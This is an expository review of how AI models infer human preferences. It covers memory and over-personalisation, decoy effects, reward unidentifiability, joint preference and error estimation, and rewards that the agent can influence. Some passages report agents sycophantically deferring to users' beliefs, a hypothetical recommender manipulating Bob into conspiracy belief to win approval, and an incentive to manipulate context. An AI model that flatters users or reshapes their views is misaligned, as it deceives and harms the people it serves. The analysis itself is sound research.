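Other studies find the same problem in different memory systems. In *OP-Bench* (2026), adding memory made unwanted personalisation worse for every model tested. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents wrongly went along with the user's beliefs 19.3% of the time without memory and between 37.5% and 44.9% of the time with it. Memory also affected the settings agents chose when calling tools, so an irrelevant preference can change an action as well as the wording of a reply.

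A preference can also be relevant but get too much weight. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private, one-to-one appointments and once added that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". She now urgently needs a dermatologist, and an assistant would be wrong to treat the practitioner's sex as the main criterion. A memory that reads "prefers female practitioners" makes this mistake likely because it omits "if possible", which showed how little the preference weighed against her other needs. The agent that learned only "likes JetBlue" also didn't know how much that preference weighed against the user's other needs.

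One simple precaution is to sort memories by area of life. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced an unsorted list with memories grouped by domain. Their best format reduced leakage between domains by 8.8% on average across seven models, without making the memories less useful. Telling the model to be selective is riskier. When Yang and Liu prompted models to apply the distilled preference only if it was relevant, all three models scored lower, even though the preference was always relevant.

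Domain labels aren't enough to determine which preferences should carry over. For example, a concern for the environment should carry over from cosmetics to cleaning products, but a taste for loud music shouldn't follow the user from the gym to the bedroom. It would help to store the reason for each preference and whether the user was speaking about one occasion or in general. A listener can partly infer the latter from the speaker's horizon. Users may still disagree about how much personalisation they want, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects their preferences between responses that use memory in different ways, and learns from them how an assistant should use what it remembers.

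## Whether one reward function describes a person in every context

An assistant that applies a preference it learned last month assumes that the user still has it and that it is relevant to today's request. The transfer theorems rely on a stronger assumption, that the person's reward function stays exactly the same when the environment changes. This can fail with real people because their choices depend on the other options available, they make mistakes, and they change their minds.

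### An option that nobody wants

In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely describes asking 100 MIT students to choose a subscription to The Economist. A second group saw the same options except the print-only subscription. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose each subscription.

| Subscription | Three options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| Online only, $59 | 16 | 68 |
| Print only, $125 | 0 | – |
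| Print and online, $125 | 84 | 32 |

This is the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes the better one more popular. Nobody chose print only, so removing it would have changed nothing if every student had a fixed score for each subscription.

Adding noise to the choices doesn't reconcile them with a fixed reward function. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the usual model of noisy choice satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The log of that ratio is the difference in reward divided by the noise. For the combined subscription against online only, it is log(84/16), or 1.66, with three options and log(32/68), or −0.75, with two. No fixed reward function, linear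 or not, gives both values.

The same thing could happen with flights. Suppose a user prefers a nonstop American flight at $200 to a nonstop JetBlue flight at $300, but switches to the $300 JetBlue flight when the list also contains the same JetBlue flight at $350. The two choices give opposite difference vectors, (−1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The only weights that fit both make JetBlue worth exactly $100, so the agent infers that the user is indifferent between the two flights and predicts neither choice.

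The effect is less general than its reputation suggests. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number for every attribute. Flight listings consist mostly of numbers, so the effect may still occur on booking sites.

A fixed reward could also explain the subscription result. A price of $125 for print alone suggests that the print edition is worth that much, which makes the combined offer look like a bargain. On this account, the extra option changes what students believe, not what they value. If the effect is instead a mistake, an agent acting for the student should ignore the extra option. A policy trained on whole option sets could learn to reproduce the effect, so it would predict choices well but might serve the student poorly.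 The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Values and mistakes that produce the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat this as a general problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, meaning the person's own way of turning values into actions, biases included. An observer sees at most the resulting policy, π = p(R). They prove that every reward function fits every policy given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and output π.

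For example, suppose a traveller always books the first flight on the page.

| What the traveller values | How the traveller chooses | What an agent that reads the whole list would book |
|---|---|---|
| Low fares | Reads only the first listing | The cheapest flight |
| High fares | Reads only the first listing | The most expensive flight |
| A place at the top of the page | Compares all the listings | The first flight |
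| Nothing in particular | Books the first flight out of habit | Any flight |

All four explanations predict the same bookings on every website, however the site sorts its flights. If the first is true and the agent infers the third, the agent mistakes a bias for a value. It then keeps booking the top flight, although it could easily read the rest of the list and need not have the bias.

When demonstrators are near-optimal, observing them in more environments can often narrow down the reward. This may not help here, because a planner could produce the observed behaviour in every environment whatever the reward.

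An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Any pair of planner and reward that reproduces the behaviour contains enough information to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. They show that three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
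- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

The second pair's reward is the old policy rewritten as scores, the same kind of reward that failed after the actions were swapped. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic pair is more complex than the useless ones because it also has to record which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed the amount people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference.

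They do prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward hardly changes their combined complexity in a reasonable programming language. So simplicity can't distinguish a traveller who wants low fares and finds them from one who wants high fares and consistently does the opposite of what would get them.

Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may think Bob's confidence means he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Calling is sensible in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell them apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

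Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because no amount of observation can supply them. Language doesn't remove the need for them, because saying "I want the cheapest flight" is also behaviour, and a listener has to assume that such statements are usually sincere. People make these assumptions all the time, and often agree about which of their friends' choices are mistakes. The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing, so it gives no reason to expect that a flight assistant with ordinary assumptions will infer reversed preferences. But a developer who assumes that people make only random errors is also assuming that every regular habit reflects a value.

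### Estimating preferences and errors together

Researchers can get around the theorem by restricting the kinds of error they allow. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) estimated preferences and five kinds of error together, then tested the estimates in other settings. The subjects were language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B), not people.

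Each model played three games, of one to five rounds, with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In the public goods game, contributing tokens costs the contributor but raises the two players' total earnings. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Every game also produces an environmental score that has no effect on earnings. With X for the model's own earnings, Y for its partner's and E for the environmental score, the assumed reward is, up to a constant factor,

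U = θ_m · [(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq · |X − Y| + θ_env · E

The weights cover money, altruism, inequality and the environment. The errors are noisy choice, discounting of later rounds, looking only one round ahead, repeating or avoiding the previous action, and occasional random choices. This list excludes the reversed planner, since none of these five errors ranks the worst action highest.

On new scenarios of the same game, the joint estimates predicted choices better than preferences fitted on the assumption of nearly perfect planning. Abels and colleagues had given the models personas with specified priorities, and the joint estimates also did better than fixing the preferences at these priorities and fitting only the errors. Fitting the preferences and fitting the errors therefore each improved the predictions.

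They then applied each fitted model to a different game without refitting it. In most comparisons, the model predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as an optimal planner that knew the persona's intended preferences. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best to the other two games.

Preferences estimated from 15 choice tasks, most of them established tests from economics and psychology, transferred less well. When the models had no persona, their choices in these tasks implied that they weighted their own and another's earnings about equally. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. The models also earned more for themselves in the last round than the task-based estimates predicted. Difficulty with planning ahead can't fully explain this gap, because no rounds remained to plan for.

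A persona with only environmental priorities shows how much the estimates could vary with the setting. The intended weight on the environment was 1.

| Setting | Average estimated weight on the environment |
|---|---|
| Collective-risk game | 0.985 |
| Choice tasks | 0.945 |
| Public goods game | 0.879 |
| Common-pool game | 0.423 |

If the preferences were identical and the method were perfect, the four numbers would be the same. Either the instruction affected behaviour less in the common-pool game, or the method failed to separate preferences from something else there. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors jointly doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

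The transfer between games is encouraging, but it included the error estimates as well as the preferences, so it doesn't show that the preferences would have transferred alone. The comparison across games was with an optimal planner, not a trained policy. Each persona and game had only one wording. The poor results from the choice tasks may be specific to language models, since Abels and colleagues note that people's scores on such tests are reliable and predict behaviour when money is at stake.

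### People who are still finding out what they like

Some errors disappear with experience. A new user of a film service may try comedies and horror before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) is a theoretical study of what an observer can infer during this process. The user's true reward function is fixed, but the user learns about it from experience. The observer sees only the user's choices.

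One version of their model assumes the user is a no-regret learner, meaning that the user's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the user by assuming the user's latest choice is the best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the user's. If there are several states, the observer remembers the latest choice in each, and the extra shortfall is at most the number of states.

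But the observer can't in general learn anything else. For example, a user who watches only thrillers has no regret if thrillers are the only good films, and none if all genres are equally good. If the service removes its thrillers, the observer has no basis for choosing what to recommend instead. The "reward" in this strategy is again the latest action rewritten as a score, and it works only while that action is available.

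The other version assumes a Boltzmann learner, which is the noisy chooser with an estimated reward in place of the true one. The estimate approaches the truth over time, but the noise stays. The observer records the share p(a) of choices that went to each option a and sets

R(a) = (1/β) · log p(a) + constant

where β measures how consistently the user picks the option they think best. If β = 1 and the user has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror 10%, thrillers score 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than horror. When the thrillers disappear, the observer expects three comedies for every horror film.

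Early experiments distort these shares, but the distortion fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the user's total error after T choices grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error goes to zero. The bound is much weaker when the user rarely picks some option, because a few choices can greatly change the logarithm of a small share.

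These results depend heavily on the type of learner. The observer infers the lower-ranked preferences from the user's persistent mistakes, but a real user may well stop watching horror after two bad films. The observer also needs to know β to get the size of the differences right. The paper contains no experiments, and it leaves open how to find rewards that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

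### Preferences that the agent itself can change

The film user's tastes were there from the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider people whose reward function really does change, sometimes because of what the agent does. They extend the Markov decision process so that each action affects both the state of the world, s, and the person's state of mind, θ:

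T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The person judges every step by a reward function R_θ that depends on θ, so an event that is bad by their old standards can be good by their new ones.

In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates each one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that maximises his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he was already a believer when it learned those preferences, it will act to keep him one. Maximising initial preferences can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that pursues this ambition for him will push him into a life he turns out to hate.

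The agent could take θ as an input to the reward, but Carroll and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide which version of the person should judge. They compare eight possible objectives, including total approval at the time, approval by the final self and approval by the initial self. Each either can encourage influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could arise prefers it to doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

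The examples are small and invented, so they don't show how often real systems change people in this way. But they undermine the definition of transfer, because it relies on the person's true reward, and Bob has two candidates for his true reward that lead to opposite conclusions.

Changes in preference are easier to handle when they come from learning new facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agent could then aim for what the person would want if they were better informed. This doesn't work for people who deliberately take up a new way of life, or who stop wanting what they can't have, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

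### Roles, norms and the inputs to the reward

A person can also want different things on the same day in different roles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a typical reward model represents how good something is as an example of its kind, such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than how good it is for the person overall. They expect such a model to be a reasonable guide in its own context but a poor one elsewhere. For an assistant that works across contexts, they propose starting from norms that suit its role and that the people concerned have agreed on, rather than from one person's preferences. They don't object to reward learning for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people can usually say how much of one value they would trade for another.

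Even travel planning can involve several contexts. The user from the first flight example has weights of +1 for JetBlue, −0.5 for each $100 of fare and −0.5 for each stop, so they should fly Delta in set B. If the same user is travelling for work and their employer pays, the weight on fare might shrink to −0.1.

| Flight in set B | Score on holiday | Score on a work trip |
|---|---|---|
| JetBlue, $600, one stop | −2.5 | −0.1 |
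| Delta, $200, nonstop | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| American, $300, nonstop | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The user prefers JetBlue for the work trip, but if the employer's rules require the cheapest flight, the assistant should book Delta. An assistant that knows the rules can get this right without having seen any work bookings, which is an advantage of norms over preferences inferred from choices.

The natural reply is to make the context c an input to the reward:

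r(x, c) = θ(c) · φ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the reply that a developer could train a separate reward model for each value, such as comfort or cost, and weight the models differently in each context. The user would set the context by choosing a mode. They accept that this may be adequate for limited systems, but describe it as solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. They also warn that a system might gain an incentive to manipulate the context.

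It also makes transfer harder. If θ(c) can take any value in each context, holiday bookings provide no evidence about work trips. Ten contexts with three weights each require thirty separate estimates, none of which apply to an eleventh context. In the extreme case, every option set counts as its own context, and the reward is as long as the policy table it was supposed to replace. Such a reward could fit the attraction effect perfectly but could not predict choices from a new list.

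A common compromise is to write θ(c) = θ₀ + δ(c) and penalise large values of δ, so that contexts share most of their weights. In a new context δ is unknown, so the agent falls back on θ₀, which again assumes a fixed reward.

Sometimes a better feature removes the problem. If the agent replaces "fare" with "fare that the user pays", the original weights lead to Delta on holiday and JetBlue on a work trip. The user's values were the same in both contexts, but the old features left out who paid. Somebody still has to find the new feature, perhaps by asking the user, and it doesn't cover the employer's rules, which the user may not care about. An instruction-following policy needs the same information, because it also has to learn which parts of a context change the right action.
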